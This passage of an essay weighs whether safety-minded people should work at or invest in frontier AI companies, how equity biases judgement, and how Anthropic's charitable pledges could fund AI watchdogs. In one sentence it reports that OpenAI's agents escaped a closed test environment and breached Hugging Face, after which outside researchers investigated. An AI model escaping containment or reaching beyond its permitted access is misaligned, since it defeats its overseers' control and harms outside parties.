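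It makes exceptions for technical safety research, some work on governance and policy, and information security, which includes stopping thieves from copying a model. These jobs can reduce risk even at a company that increases it overall. For example, preventing the theft of a reckless company's model is useful, but improving that company's public image is not. Safety researchers inside a company may also have more computing power and better colleagues than they would elsewhere. 80,000 Hours says many of these jobs are hard to fill, so someone who takes one is more likely to do work that would otherwise not get done.

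Even good safety research can speed up AI. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, made models easier to control but also far more useful. 80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk overall, though it acknowledges disagreement about which research does. It also says that training ever larger models probably speeds up dangerous AI more than building applications does, although a popular application attracts money for the next model.

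80,000 Hours' advice on working at AI companies has become more cautious. The 2023 version of *Should you work at a leading AI lab?* said that "many roles" could do a lot to reduce risk, and the current version says "some roles". In the forum edition of *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, the organization explained that it had become more worried about working for these companies because of events over the previous year, including Sam Altman's return to OpenAI and the departure of several OpenAI safety staff.

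80,000 Hours has not changed its overall verdict since. In May 2026, Benjamin Todd still said "it's complicated" in *Your Biggest Lever*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. Two months later, *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) announced that 80,000 Hours would stop listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change, because AI had become an "all-hands-on-deck situation". This steers experienced people towards AI, but 80,000 Hours gave no new advice on whether they should join a frontier company.

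Critics see the job board as endorsing these companies because it lists some of their jobs. One complained that it advertised software and IT support jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic to readers who might never see the review's warnings. 80,000 Hours removed one of the listings and has added links to the review beside jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its staff say they do not list capabilities jobs at frontier companies. They also say they do not list harmful jobs in the hope that a conscientious applicant will do less damage than somebody else, which would rule out George's job at the weapons laboratory.

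### Eleven anonymous answers

As part of its review, 80,000 Hours asked 22 people it considered well informed whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take a job that advances AI capabilities, and 11 answered anonymously. By a rough count, four opposed such work by default, three thought the movement worried about it too much, and four said it depended on the job or the person. 80,000 Hours deliberately asked people with a range of views, so the split does not show what most experts believe. It has since run two more surveys, but the review does not include their results.

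The opponents thought the work used up time that safety researchers needed. One compared AI companies to businesses pulling an asteroid towards Earth, hoping to profit. Another said that a few top researchers account for so much of the progress that a talented person who chooses safety over capabilities both slows the dangerous work and advances the research that might make it safe.

On the other side, the expert who gave the figure of 6,000 thought safety-minded people could influence AI organisations from within, and that the distinction between safety and capabilities work was often too unclear to guide career choices. Another thought that one engineer usually did little harm, and that better safety research at the company, or the engineer's own skills and contacts, could easily outweigh it.

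One expert favoured capabilities jobs for very senior people who would press for safety, and for people who wanted to learn, provided they kept friends who worried about AI. The same expert advised against taking a junior job mainly to lobby the company. Another expert cared most about trust between the leading companies, and thought a job was probably worth taking if the worker could honestly lower by 1% one company's estimate of the chance that a rival would betray it. A reduction of 0.1% might be too small. Few workers could measure an effect of either size, and the expert advised anyone unable to judge it to stay out of capabilities research.

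Several experts who disagreed about the work itself gave similar warnings that workers absorb their colleagues' views, and that someone who joins to learn may keep accepting promotions and never move to safety work.

### The case for always refusing

Joe Rogero, who writes about the danger of superhuman AI, says several promising software engineers have asked him whether to work at a frontier AI company, and he always tells them no. He thinks these companies mainly produce research that brings superhuman machines closer, and that none of them is on track to make such machines safe.

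Rogero would advise against working for an AI company even to do only safety research. RLHF helped turn language models into marketable chatbots, and developers can use tests of dangerous abilities as targets for improving a product. He credits Anthropic and Google DeepMind with important safety research, but expects them to exploit any finding that also makes AI more capable. He doubts that one more researcher would noticeably improve humanity's chances, and warns that a confidentiality agreement might stop that researcher from taking a discovery elsewhere.

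Todd accepts that safety research sometimes speeds up AI, but he thinks rapid AI progress without any safety research would be more frightening. He attributes much of the disagreement over these jobs to how likely people think catastrophe is. That cannot be the whole explanation, because some people who think the risk is high work at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment research, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Holden Karnofsky, who also works there, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that if humanity stays reckless, the odds of things going well are about even. Their main disagreement with Rogero seems to be over whether research at these companies can still reduce the danger.

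#### Sounding the alarm

Rogero has three doubts about joining an AI company to warn the world from inside. Companies will probably share their most important secrets only with senior staff. A whistleblower usually gets only one chance, because the company will then keep them away from sensitive work. And there may never be a single piece of evidence clear enough for outsiders to recognise the danger, so a would-be whistleblower may wait too long.

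Recent resignations partly support him. El Observador's *La lista de investigadores que dejaron OpenAI y Anthropic con advertencias públicas* (2026) counts 12 departures with public criticism since Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. One of those who left, William Saunders, later testified to the US Senate. But it is hard for a government to act on a warning like Mrinank Sharma's. When he resigned as head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team in February 2026, he warned that the world was "in peril" without saying exactly why he was leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

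Jacob Coxon's resignation in September had a much bigger effect. He had spent three years researching model training, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Hubinger publicly agreed with him about the danger and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that the most senior employees were the most worried. Public attention to AI risk surged in the following days, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #81*, though the heads of AI companies also contributed by calling for a slowdown.

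Coxon's warning mattered because he had helped build the technology and people still at the company confirmed that they shared his fears. Someone who only owned shares could not have done that. Coxon did not need to reveal a secret, but he did have to give up his job to make the warning, while Hubinger and Marks did not have to give up theirs.

#### Changing the company from within

Rogero finds it hard to imagine a new employee slowing down a frontier company. The employee would have to reach an influential position without adopting the company's outlook, push it to act against its commercial interests, and survive the backlash long enough to make a difference. Most of the people at OpenAI who cared especially about safety have left. Todd similarly concludes that people who disagree with a company's mission tend to last only a couple of years.

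Employees can achieve more by acting together. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI development. Zvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that the number of signatories soon reached 1,224 and that both companies endorsed the statement. Shareholders with a few thousand dollars each would have struggled to get that response.

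The signatories, however, asked for preparations rather than an immediate slowdown. This made it easier for people with different views to sign and for their employers to agree. Nolan reports that by the end of August, OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. The employees had shown that concern was widespread inside the companies, but they had not shown that they could stop a project.

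#### Experience and replacements

Rogero also argues against joining a frontier company to gain experience. He says that anyone good enough to get a machine learning research job there can probably already do good research elsewhere, and that the companies offer little mentoring. 80,000 Hours, however, considers these companies among the best places to learn about AI and make useful contacts. Rogero's argument is more convincing for skilled researchers than for people starting in security or policy, who may have more to learn from seeing how a company works.

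Some applicants say that the job will go to someone less careful if they turn it down. Rogero replies that they are assuming they would not advance capabilities more than the other candidate, would improve safety, and could not do more good by working on policy. He thinks policymakers are more concerned than many engineers realise, and that a crisis could quickly make strict rules possible. He would rather see technical people prepare those rules or join outside groups such as METR and Redwood Research.

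These replies are good arguments against taking capabilities jobs, most of which 80,000 Hours also advises people to avoid. They are less convincing as a reason to refuse every job at an AI company. Somebody who protects a model from theft, for instance, can be useful without changing the chief executive's mind. Zvi, who takes a middle position, considers a safety job reasonable if the applicant has checked that the work will not improve capabilities, but he strongly opposes building more capable AI to advance one's career.

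### Why Joe Carlsmith went to Anthropic

Carlsmith announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Open Philanthropy, where he had worked for nearly seven years, to help Anthropic write its guidelines for Claude's character and behaviour. He thought his background in philosophy suited him to the work, though he was not sure it was the best thing he could do.

Carlsmith took seriously the objection that better guidelines would achieve little, because the worst disasters may involve AI systems that don't follow their guidelines. Even a simple rule against taking over the world is useless if the system disobeys it. But a system might also cause harm by following badly written guidelines too closely, and he expected the wording to matter for other dangers as well, such as people using AI to seize power.

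Carlsmith tentatively judged that Anthropic does more good than harm, but said he might work there even if it did not. He assumes by default that employees strengthen whatever their employer is already doing, so someone who joins a harmful company will usually make things worse. A particular job can be an exception if it does enough good to outweigh that harm. He knows safety researchers at organisations he considers more likely to be harmful than Anthropic, and thinks some of them are right to work there.

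That does not settle whether such a job is morally permissible. A person might still object to taking part, or think they should make the choice they would want everyone in a similar position to make. Carlsmith raises both possibilities but relies mainly on his intuition that people he knows have chosen well. His intuition is some evidence against ruling out all such jobs, although people find it hard to judge their friends' careers impartially.

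He also thinks no private company should be able to put everyone alive at risk this way. He supports an international agreement to stop everyone from building superintelligence until people understand far better how to make it safe, and thinks Anthropic should be ready to help bring one about. He doesn't conclude that Anthropic should shut down alone, or that nobody who fears AI should work there.

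Some people argue that Carlsmith should campaign full-time for an agreement to pause AI development. He replies that a pause mostly buys time for safety research, so somebody has to do that research. He adds that an AI company can help make the case for a pause by sharing evidence of danger. A critic thought Carlsmith's post read like a full justification for not working at Anthropic, and suggested that he could do more good as a lobbyist or diplomat. Another reader answered that Carlsmith weighed the arguments differently.

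Carlsmith answers some objections better than others. He admits that he is making the concentration of safety researchers at Anthropic worse, but he thinks his particular project fits much better there than anywhere else and that having like-minded colleagues brings some benefits. That may be true for him, but if every recruit reasons the same way, universities, governments and nonprofits will keep losing people.

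He negotiated over free speech before he joined. Anthropic must approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can write freely about other subjects, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He tells its communications staff what he plans to write about AI. He recognises that social pressure, confidential information or lack of time could still silence him, and says he would see that as a strong reason to leave. Few applicants have the standing to negotiate similar terms.

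He published his disagreements with Anthropic, including his greater fear of misaligned AI, to avoid implying that he approved of everything it did. He also accepted that his choice sent a signal, because he did feel more comfortable working there than at some of its competitors. His post probably helped readers who followed the debate, but many others will learn only that a respected writer on AI risk joined the company. That is close to what Wei Dai wanted to avoid when he declined to invest.

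### Three jobs compared

We can also use the earlier estimates to compare a safety researcher, a capabilities engineer and a salesperson who donates half her pay, though the inputs for each job are invented.

If the safety researcher's work speeds up AI a twentieth as much as an engineer's, it causes about 670 expected deaths a year. If roughly 10,000 people work on AI risk and together lower it by one percentage point a year, each person's equal share of the credit is 8,000 expected lives saved a year. If they lower it by only a hundredth of a point, each share is 80.

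The salesperson earns $400,000 and gives away $200,000. She could have earned $200,000 elsewhere and donated $100,000, so the AI job adds $100,000 to her giving. She also brings in $250,000 more for the company than the next candidate would have, after the cost of serving the customers. This helps the company at least as much as raising $250,000 by selling new shares, because it gives up no ownership.

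| Worker | Expected deaths from a year's work | Expected lives saved by a year's work or extra donations |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | 670 | 80 to 8,000 |
| Capabilities engineer, if the next candidate is 90% as good | 1,330 | None from the work itself |
| Salesperson giving to global health | 285 | 33 |
| Salesperson giving to AI safety | 285 | 80 to 8,000 |

The safety researcher has to compare the job with similar work elsewhere. If a nonprofit would let them do 70% as much good without speeding up AI, the company job is better only if the whole field lowers the risk by more than about 0.28 percentage points a year. If the field lowers it by one point, the optimistic figure, the company job is much better. But if the researcher's findings speed up AI half as much as an engineer's work, as Rogero might expect, the nonprofit is better even at one point. The researcher would need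 to know what the company will do with the findings, and to watch for attempts to move them into other work. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for safety jobs to try out for different ones.

The capabilities engineer has the weakest case. Offsetting 1,330 expected deaths through global health donations would take about $4 million every year. The job could be worthwhile if it led to important safety work or gave the engineer real influence, but those benefits are uncertain and may come years later, while the work speeds up AI development immediately. An engineer who shares effective altruists' usual fears about AI should probably look for another job.

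Earning to give is hard to defend if the salesperson donates to global health. Donating her extra $100,000 would offset the harm from only about $29,000 of new money for the company, much less than she brings in. Donations to AI safety might do far more good than her work does harm, but they might also do less. At the highest estimate, they would save 28 times as many lives as her work is expected to end, well below the ratio of 100 that 80,000 Hours uses as a rough guide for harmful jobs.

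She would probably also find it harder to leave than she expects. Pay that rises the longer someone stays can become "golden handcuffs", and taking part of it in shares would create another conflict of interest. Todd advises people to be suspicious when they conclude that the most useful job in the world is at a famous company that pays well. He suggests writing down in advance what would make them resign, and finding friends who will challenge that conclusion.

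By these estimates, all three workers speed up AI more than someone who buys $1 million of listed shares, which implies between about one and 23 expected deaths. A person who only wants money to donate would therefore do less harm by taking a well-paid job in another industry, even if they bought listed AI shares with their savings. Working for an AI company is easier to justify if the job directly reduces the risk, because owning shares doesn't let an investor do that work.

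## Does owning AI shares bias a person's judgement about AI risk?

Owning part of an AI company can distort people's beliefs, so that a worrying safety test result looks less worrying to them than it should. It can also make a dangerous decision profitable for them, which is a separate problem even if they see the danger clearly. Wei Dai was thinking of the first problem when he worried that Anthropic shares would bias him.

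Owning shares can also sway a person's decisions even when she judges the risk correctly. Anthropic's employees held equity worth an average of nearly $44 million each just after the listing. Suppose one of them must decide whether to delay a new model, and a delay would cut the share price by 10% and the risk of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points. She would lose $4.4 million. Even if she values her own life at $100 million, the extra safety is worth only $100,000 to her. If she puts her own interests first, she will release the model, even though a delay would save 8 million lives in expectation.

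Outside shareholders cannot delay a model, so their shares matter mainly by affecting what they believe, say and campaign for. Someone with 1% of a $100,000 pension in Anthropic would lose $100 if the price fell by 10%, which is unlikely to change their views. But an early investor with millions in the company could lose a lot of money by criticising it or lobbying for strict regulation, and may also know people there who want them to support it.

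### The argument over Carlsmith's equity

When Joe Carlsmith announced that he was joining Anthropic, he acknowledged that its equity might distort his incentives. A critic asked why he was comfortable taking it, given that he would be helping to shape Claude's character. The critic thought a basic precaution was to ensure that he would not lose a fortune if he found evidence that a model was unsafe. Ideally, the critic thought, people in such jobs would also sell their shares in other AI companies, but this was less urgent because staff have far more influence over their own company's value than over other companies' value.

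Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real and involved both problems. He decided to accept the equity for now, because there was too much money at stake to turn down casually. He wanted the money partly so he could donate, and he thought many effective altruists should be glad that some Anthropic employees had kept their equity, depending on how much they gave away and to whom. He also wanted security, the freedom to fund his own projects, and money to help his family and perhaps raise children. He said he would keep discussing it with colleagues and friends, and would give up the equity if he came to think he should.

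The answer was unusually frank, but the plan relies on the person who has the conflict of interest to judge when it has become too serious. If Anthropic does well, giving up the shares will also cost him more each year.

An Anthropic employee with equity in the company said that his shares hardly affected his decisions. He had often argued internally for things that would cost Anthropic money, and could not remember ever thinking about his shares when he did. He said that if he cared that much about his wealth, he would put more effort into reducing his taxes. He thought his social circle and his secure, high-status job biased him far more, and that living in Berkeley or San Francisco probably affected people's views on AI ten times as much as equity did.

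Another participant replied that people do not notice everything that influences them, so not thinking about the money proves little. The employee accepted that readers had no particular reason to believe him, but was still confident he was right. Someone else was less worried about greed than about honourable people in unclear situations. It will rarely be obvious that a particular decision endangers humanity, which makes the profitable choice easy to rationalise.

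Another participant said that if colleagues bias people more than shares do, employees should refuse the shares and also plan for their colleagues' influence. The same participant thought people who expect AI to go badly should guard against their friends' influence too.

### What auditors and agents believed

Experiments on conflicts of interest give some support to both the employee and his critics. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 professional auditors five cases in which accounting rules had no clear answer. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and the other half that they worked for an outside investor. Those hired by the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor, even though the client was imaginary and nobody's pay depended on the answer. The auditors'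 own valuations differed in the same direction, but that difference could have been due to chance.

In a second experiment, 112 people worked in groups of four: a buyer and a seller negotiating over a company, and an agent for each. The agents advised their clients, then privately estimated what the company was worth. They earned a $3 bonus for coming within $3 million of an expert panel's figure of $14 million. Sellers' agents put the value at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The agents knew their role had influenced them, but thought it explained only about $1 million of the $7.8 million gap.

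Some agents received a fixed fee, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some hoped the client would reward them afterwards. How they were paid made no significant difference to their private estimates. In a third experiment, every agent received a fixed fee, and there was still a gap of about $5 million. Moore and colleagues suggest that people may recognise the influence of money more easily than the influence of loyalty.

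These results fit the employee's view that belonging to a company biases people more than owning part of it. They also weaken the case for his confidence, because the agents could not tell how biased they were even when they had a reason to correct for it. The results do not show that $44 million is harmless. Agents with a stake in the price earned only 50 cents for each $1 million they gained for their client, and with only 56 agents divided among six conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of money.

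*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" for the way professionals become compromised without realising it. An employee who joins an AI company to make it safer seems vulnerable to this, because each small concession can look reasonable at the time.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

The easiest response to a conflict of interest is to disclose it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested how well disclosure works by having students guess the value of coins in six jars. About half of the 147 participants were estimators, who saw each jar for ten seconds and earned more for accurate guesses. The rest were advisers, who could examine the jars closely before suggesting a value to an estimator. Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, gives the full design and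 results.

One group of advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. Two other groups earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and in one of these, a note in large type told the estimator so. The jars contained $18.16 on average.

| What the adviser earned more for | Average advice | Amount by which advice exceeded the adviser's private estimate | Estimators' average error |
|---|---|---|---|
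| An accurate guess | $16.48 | $0.82 | $5.25 |
| A high guess, not disclosed | $20.16 | $3.32 | $5.14 |
| A high guess, disclosed | $24.16 | $7.10 | $6.69 |

Disclosure raised the advice by $4, while the gap between the advice and the estimators' guesses grew by only about $2.50. The estimators therefore did worse with disclosure than without it. Advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected estimators to discount the advice. They may also have felt less guilty about misleading someone who knew about the conflict of interest.

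The design was flawed because most participants underestimated what the jars held, so inflated advice sometimes brought them closer to the truth. Cain and his colleagues therefore ran another experiment, in which 261 people estimated the prices of four local houses that had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Advisers with no conflict of interest suggested about $204,000 on average. Those with a conflict suggested about $236,000 if they did not disclose it and $255,000 if they had to disclose it in their own handwriting. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) conclude in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* that exaggeration and a feeling of moral licence can both make disclosure backfire.

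The coin experiment also directly tested whether money changes beliefs. After giving advice, advisers wrote down what they thought each jar was worth and could earn a bonus for being right. Those with a conflict gave average figures of $16.79 and $16.95, against $15.62 for those without one, a difference that could have been due to chance. The money clearly changed what advisers told other people, but it had much less effect, if any, on what they believed. If AI shares work the same way, they would distort what shareholders say in public more than what they believe.

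Other researchers have found that disclosure reduces bias when advisers have a reputation to protect, face penalties or follow strong professional norms. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) reply that those experiments made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying. A biased AI forecaster, by contrast, may never be caught, because nobody can check whether the true risk of extinction is 2% or 20%.

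Cain and Banker also describe patients who follow a doctor's biased advice after the doctor discloses a conflict of interest, because they do not want to seem distrustful. This is less of a problem with AI risk, because someone reading a forum post can ignore it without offending anyone and can easily find other writers who own no AI shares.

### Karnofsky's disclosures

The 2017 announcement of the OpenAI grant disclosed Holden Karnofsky's family ties to AI companies. In later forum comments, Karnofsky wrote that his wife, Daniela Amodei, had equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. She had made a pledge, not legally binding, to give 80% of her Anthropic equity to charity, but had pledged none of her OpenAI equity. He said he often opened meetings by mentioning the conflict in case the other person did not know. He would not reveal how much the equity was worth because he thought readers did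 not need the figure.

He did not claim to be unbiased, but he objected when people assumed he must agree with Anthropic because of his marriage. In a comment quoted in the thread *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, he said the world would pause AI development if it were up to him. He also believed that almost everything he advocated would reduce the equity's value, if it had any effect.

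Karnofsky's support for a global pause goes against his family's financial interest, so his conflict of interest is no reason to discount it. The conflict matters more when he defends Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause even if other companies did not, because keeping that promise could have done the company serious financial harm. He may be right about both, but his defence of Anthropic deserves closer scrutiny.

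Disclosing his conflict of interest also did not limit how much power Karnofsky could have. When he was starting to explore AI safety standards, he said the conflict might restrict him to giving advice, or even keep him out of the field. He later joined Anthropic to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy (Fortune, 2025). The conflict was public by then, but no outsider had a say in whether he should take the job.

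### Pledging the shares

A pledge to donate shares reduces the owner's personal stake, but the remaining stake can still be very large. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, and KSL values that 80% at $112 billion at the offer price. They would keep about $28 billion, or $4 billion each on average. A 10% fall in the share price would still cost the average founder $400 million.

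The employee in the exchange had gone further in one respect by making a legally binding pledge to give half his equity to charity. He could not easily back out if he came to disagree with the cause or wanted a bigger house. But he had begun to wonder whether the pledge was a mistake, because it ruled out spending the money on political campaigns, which might do more good.

The table compares the main remedies for the employee with $44 million in equity, assuming a safety decision lowers the share price by 10%. Some early employees can get a three-to-one match, in company shares, on donations of up to half their equity.

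| Remedy | Employee's own loss | Charities' loss | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure alone | $4.4 million | None | The whole financial conflict |
| Binding pledge of half | $2.2 million | $2.2 million | A personal stake of $22 million |
| Binding pledge of half, matched three to one | $2.2 million | $8.8 million | The same stake, and more charity money tied to the price |
| Moving all the shares into a nonprofit | None | $4.4 million | The owner's hopes for the nonprofit |
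| Equal pay in cash | None | None | Loyalty to the company and fear of losing the job |
| Refusing equity without replacement | None | None | The same pressures, with less money to donate |

For a committed effective altruist, a matched pledge could even make the conflict worse. Before the pledge, she has $44 million that depends on Anthropic's success. Afterwards, she has $22 million of her own and $88 million for charities she cares about, a total of $110 million. Her personal stake is smaller, but she has more reason to want the share price to rise.

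The employee in the exchange estimated that if he gave up his own shares, 99% of his altruistic reason to want Anthropic to succeed would remain. His colleagues have far more equity than he does and will probably fund many of the same causes.

An impartial person would count more money for charity as a benefit, so wanting it isn't corrupt, but it can still lead to a dangerous decision if she slightly misjudges the risk. Suppose half of the employees' $232 billion in equity eventually goes to charity. A 10% fall in the share price would then cost charities $11.6 billion, enough to save about 3.9 million lives at $3,000 each, assuming they could spend that much so well. The delay in the earlier example saves 8 million lives in expectation, so an impartial employee should still choose it. But if she thinks the delay would lower the risk by 0.04 percentage points when the true figure is 0.1,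 she will expect it to save only 3.2 million lives and will release the model, even if she wants no money for herself.

### Moving or refusing the money

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna gave up their entire personal stake in Anthropic by moving it into an undisclosed nonprofit, according to KSL. Moskovitz can now call for AI companies to slow down, or defend one of them, without people suspecting that he wants to get richer. But he may still want the nonprofit to have more money to give. Outsiders also can't see who decides when to sell the shares, and knowing this would help them judge how independent he is.

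Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so even those who want to end their conflict of interest may have to wait.

Paying safety staff in cash instead of shares would avoid that. Carlsmith distinguished between replacing their equity with cash of similar value and expecting them to accept much lower pay. Lower pay could push researchers who care about both safety and money into work on making models more capable. Matching the value of the equity need not be a great burden for a company of Anthropic's size. If it gave 200 safety researchers an extra $1 million a year each in place of shares, the annual cost would be about 1% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic would also need to stop them from buying its shares on the stock market.

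The members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company, according to Anthropic. The argument for that rule also applies to employees whose judgement could delay a model's release. But in the experiments, agents paid a fixed fee still favoured their own side. Paying these employees in cash instead of shares would remove their financial reward for a dangerous release, but not the bias that comes from working at the company.

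People in the exchange disagreed about whether refusing equity makes a warning more convincing. One argued that a warning is more convincing if the speaker will lose money when people act on it. Another thought this might work inside a company, where an employee could tell colleagues that everyone's shares would lose value, including their own. Outsiders, however, often think talk of extinction is good for business because it makes the technology sound powerful, so they may trust only someone with nothing to gain.

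Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic tested whether owning shares biases judgement about AI risk. He left after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop*. He said this meant he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". In his resignation post, he had insisted that the fears of people building AI were "not a marketing stunt". By the time he was interviewed, the post had more than 115 million views. His decision to give up equity cannot explain the post's early spread, because Axios didn't report it until later.

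Coxon still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he could have gained by damaging a competitor. But Nolan reports that Coxon accused AI companies in general of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", and a slowdown across the industry would probably have reduced the value of his OpenAI shares too. The researchers who publicly supported him still worked at Anthropic and presumably had equity to lose. The warning was harder to dismiss as a sales pitch or a former employee's grudge because it came both from someone who had given up his stake in Anthropic and from people who had probably kept theirs.

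## What happens when charities and watchdogs live on AI wealth?

A nonprofit that owns no AI shares can still depend on people who do. Anthropic's founders and staff have promised to give away a large part of their fortunes, and some of the money will probably go to organisations that test AI models, investigate accidents and advise governments. The money could pay for work that nobody else would fund, but it could also tie those organisations' budgets to the success of the companies they are supposed to check.

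### Given, bound and promised

Published estimates of Anthropic's charitable money range from $38 billion to $156 billion, but charities have received almost none of it yet.

In August 2026, Anthropic employees donated some of their shares. The company matched those gifts in October with about 28 million non-voting shares worth $2 billion, according to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*. Anthropic gives one share for each share donated by staff offered jobs on or after 17 May 2024, and up to three for people who joined earlier. The employees' own gifts were therefore worth between $0.7 billion and $2 billion.

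Anthropic and its employees have pledged far more. About half the staff take part in the matching programme, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September, according to UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which summarises a TechCrunch estimate. TechCrunch valued the employees' pledges at $23 billion and the company's match at $53 billion, based on a price of about $95 a share. At least some of the pledges are legally binding, but the company pays its part only when an employee gives. Other shareholders bear the cost of the match, because the extra shares come to about 3% of the company.

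The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund is due to receive 5% of the company's shares, nearly 850 million, and another two percentage points if the share price passes $124.50. The fund is a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic. Steven Dean, a law professor at Boston University, points out in Marketplace's *Anthropic and Elon Musk announced big philanthropic plans. But who benefits?* (2026) that such a company does not have to give anything away, and that Anthropic could take the money back. A private foundation with the same assets would have to pay out about 5% a year, or $3.5 billion. Shareholders were to vote on the fund after the listing, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic expands AI support for nonprofits*. Since the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, they can probably approve it alone.

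The founders' pledge to give away 80% of their equity is the largest commitment, but also the easiest to break because it isn't legally binding. The amended prospectus lists about 1.7 billion shares for the seven founders, and 80% of those shares are worth roughly the $112 billion that KSL reported.

| Commitment | Shares | Value at the $83 offer price | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company match for August's gifts | 28 million | $2.3 billion | Given |
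| Company match for later gifts | Over 550 million | $46 billion | Owed once employees give |
| Employees' pledges | About 240 million | $20 billion | At least partly binding |
| Public Benefit Fund | About 850 million | $71 billion | Under Anthropic's control |
| Founders' pledge | About 1.35 billion | $112 billion | Promised, revocable |

The last four rows add up to about $249 billion, a sixth of Anthropic's value at that price. Anthropic's own figure is roughly 20% of its shares.

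Estimates differ partly because Anthropic's share price keeps changing. The fund alone is worth $71 billion at the offer price and would be worth $100 billion if Anthropic reached a valuation of $2 trillion. The estimates also cover different donors. TechCrunch's $156 billion leaves out the founders. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* gives $38 billion for the founders alone, based on Anthropic's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates $370 billion, which includes the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI.

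Little of the money can move quickly. Employees could sell 10% of their shares at the listing and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, they must fix the number, price and date of each sale well in advance. Across the whole company, up to 1.6 billion shares become available in the first 76 days, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. The largest release, of up to 3 billion, comes after the first-quarter results or in mid-May 2027, whichever is earlier. The founders must also wait for those results before selling a portion of their shares, Legal 500 notes.

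Even a completed gift may not reach a working charity for years. Some employees will use donor-advised funds, which are accounts that hold money irrevocably given to charity. Donors can recommend later where the money should go, and American law sets no deadline for spending it.

### The case for taking the money

At the $3,000 per life used earlier, $1 billion given to GiveWell's recommended charities would save about 333,000 people, most of them small children. GiveWell's estimates vary by programme and country, and some in recent years have been closer to $5,500, which would mean about 182,000 people saved. A donor who could give this money but kept the shares instead would need a very good reason.

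The charities can probably absorb the first billion or two. Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion in July, partly because it expected more donors to follow. But the charities could not absorb all the money at $3,000 per life saved. At that price, spending a tenth of the $249 billion each year would save more than 8 million people annually, while only about 5 million children under five die each year from all causes. The cost per life would have to rise steeply well before spending reached that level. Direct cash transfers could absorb more. GiveDirectly, which sends money to poor households by phone, has been building a supply chain for $15 handsets so that it can reach many more people.

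Philanthropy also pays for AI safety work that neither companies nor governments do well. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test environment and breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI called in two organisations, including Redwood Research, whose chief scientist spent six days on OpenAI's premises with two METR researchers, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Coefficient Giving had awarded Redwood the $36m eight months before the breach.

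Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, says Redwood clearly would not exist without donors. In Smith's (2026) interview, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, he argues that government AI institutes have struggled to keep staff, and that regulators could later hire the experts donors are training now. One billion dollars would fund 27 grants the size of Redwood's. All donors together gave AI safety nonprofits only about $1.6 billion in 2026.

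Refusing donated Anthropic shares would not make AI safer. The shares already exist, so the donor keeps them if a charity turns them down, and Anthropic receives nothing if the charity accepts and sells them. Someone who thinks nobody should have invested in the company in 2021 can still want its shareholders to buy bed nets in 2027. Accepting the shares does little harm to a malaria charity, since nobody relies on it to judge whether an AI model is safe.

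More money will not help much, though, if nobody has time to decide where it should go. In late 2025 Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team had three grant investigators, who had handled more than $140 million that year, or about $47 million each. One insider guesses that 30 to 60 people worldwide do this work seriously. At the same rate, they could handle $1.4 billion to $2.8 billion a year, roughly what the field already spends.

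### Paid by the people they check

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky has acknowledged that many Anthropic employees belong to the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits best placed to do the reviewing. Such a nonprofit would own no shares, but it would still have reason to care what donors who own them think of its reports.

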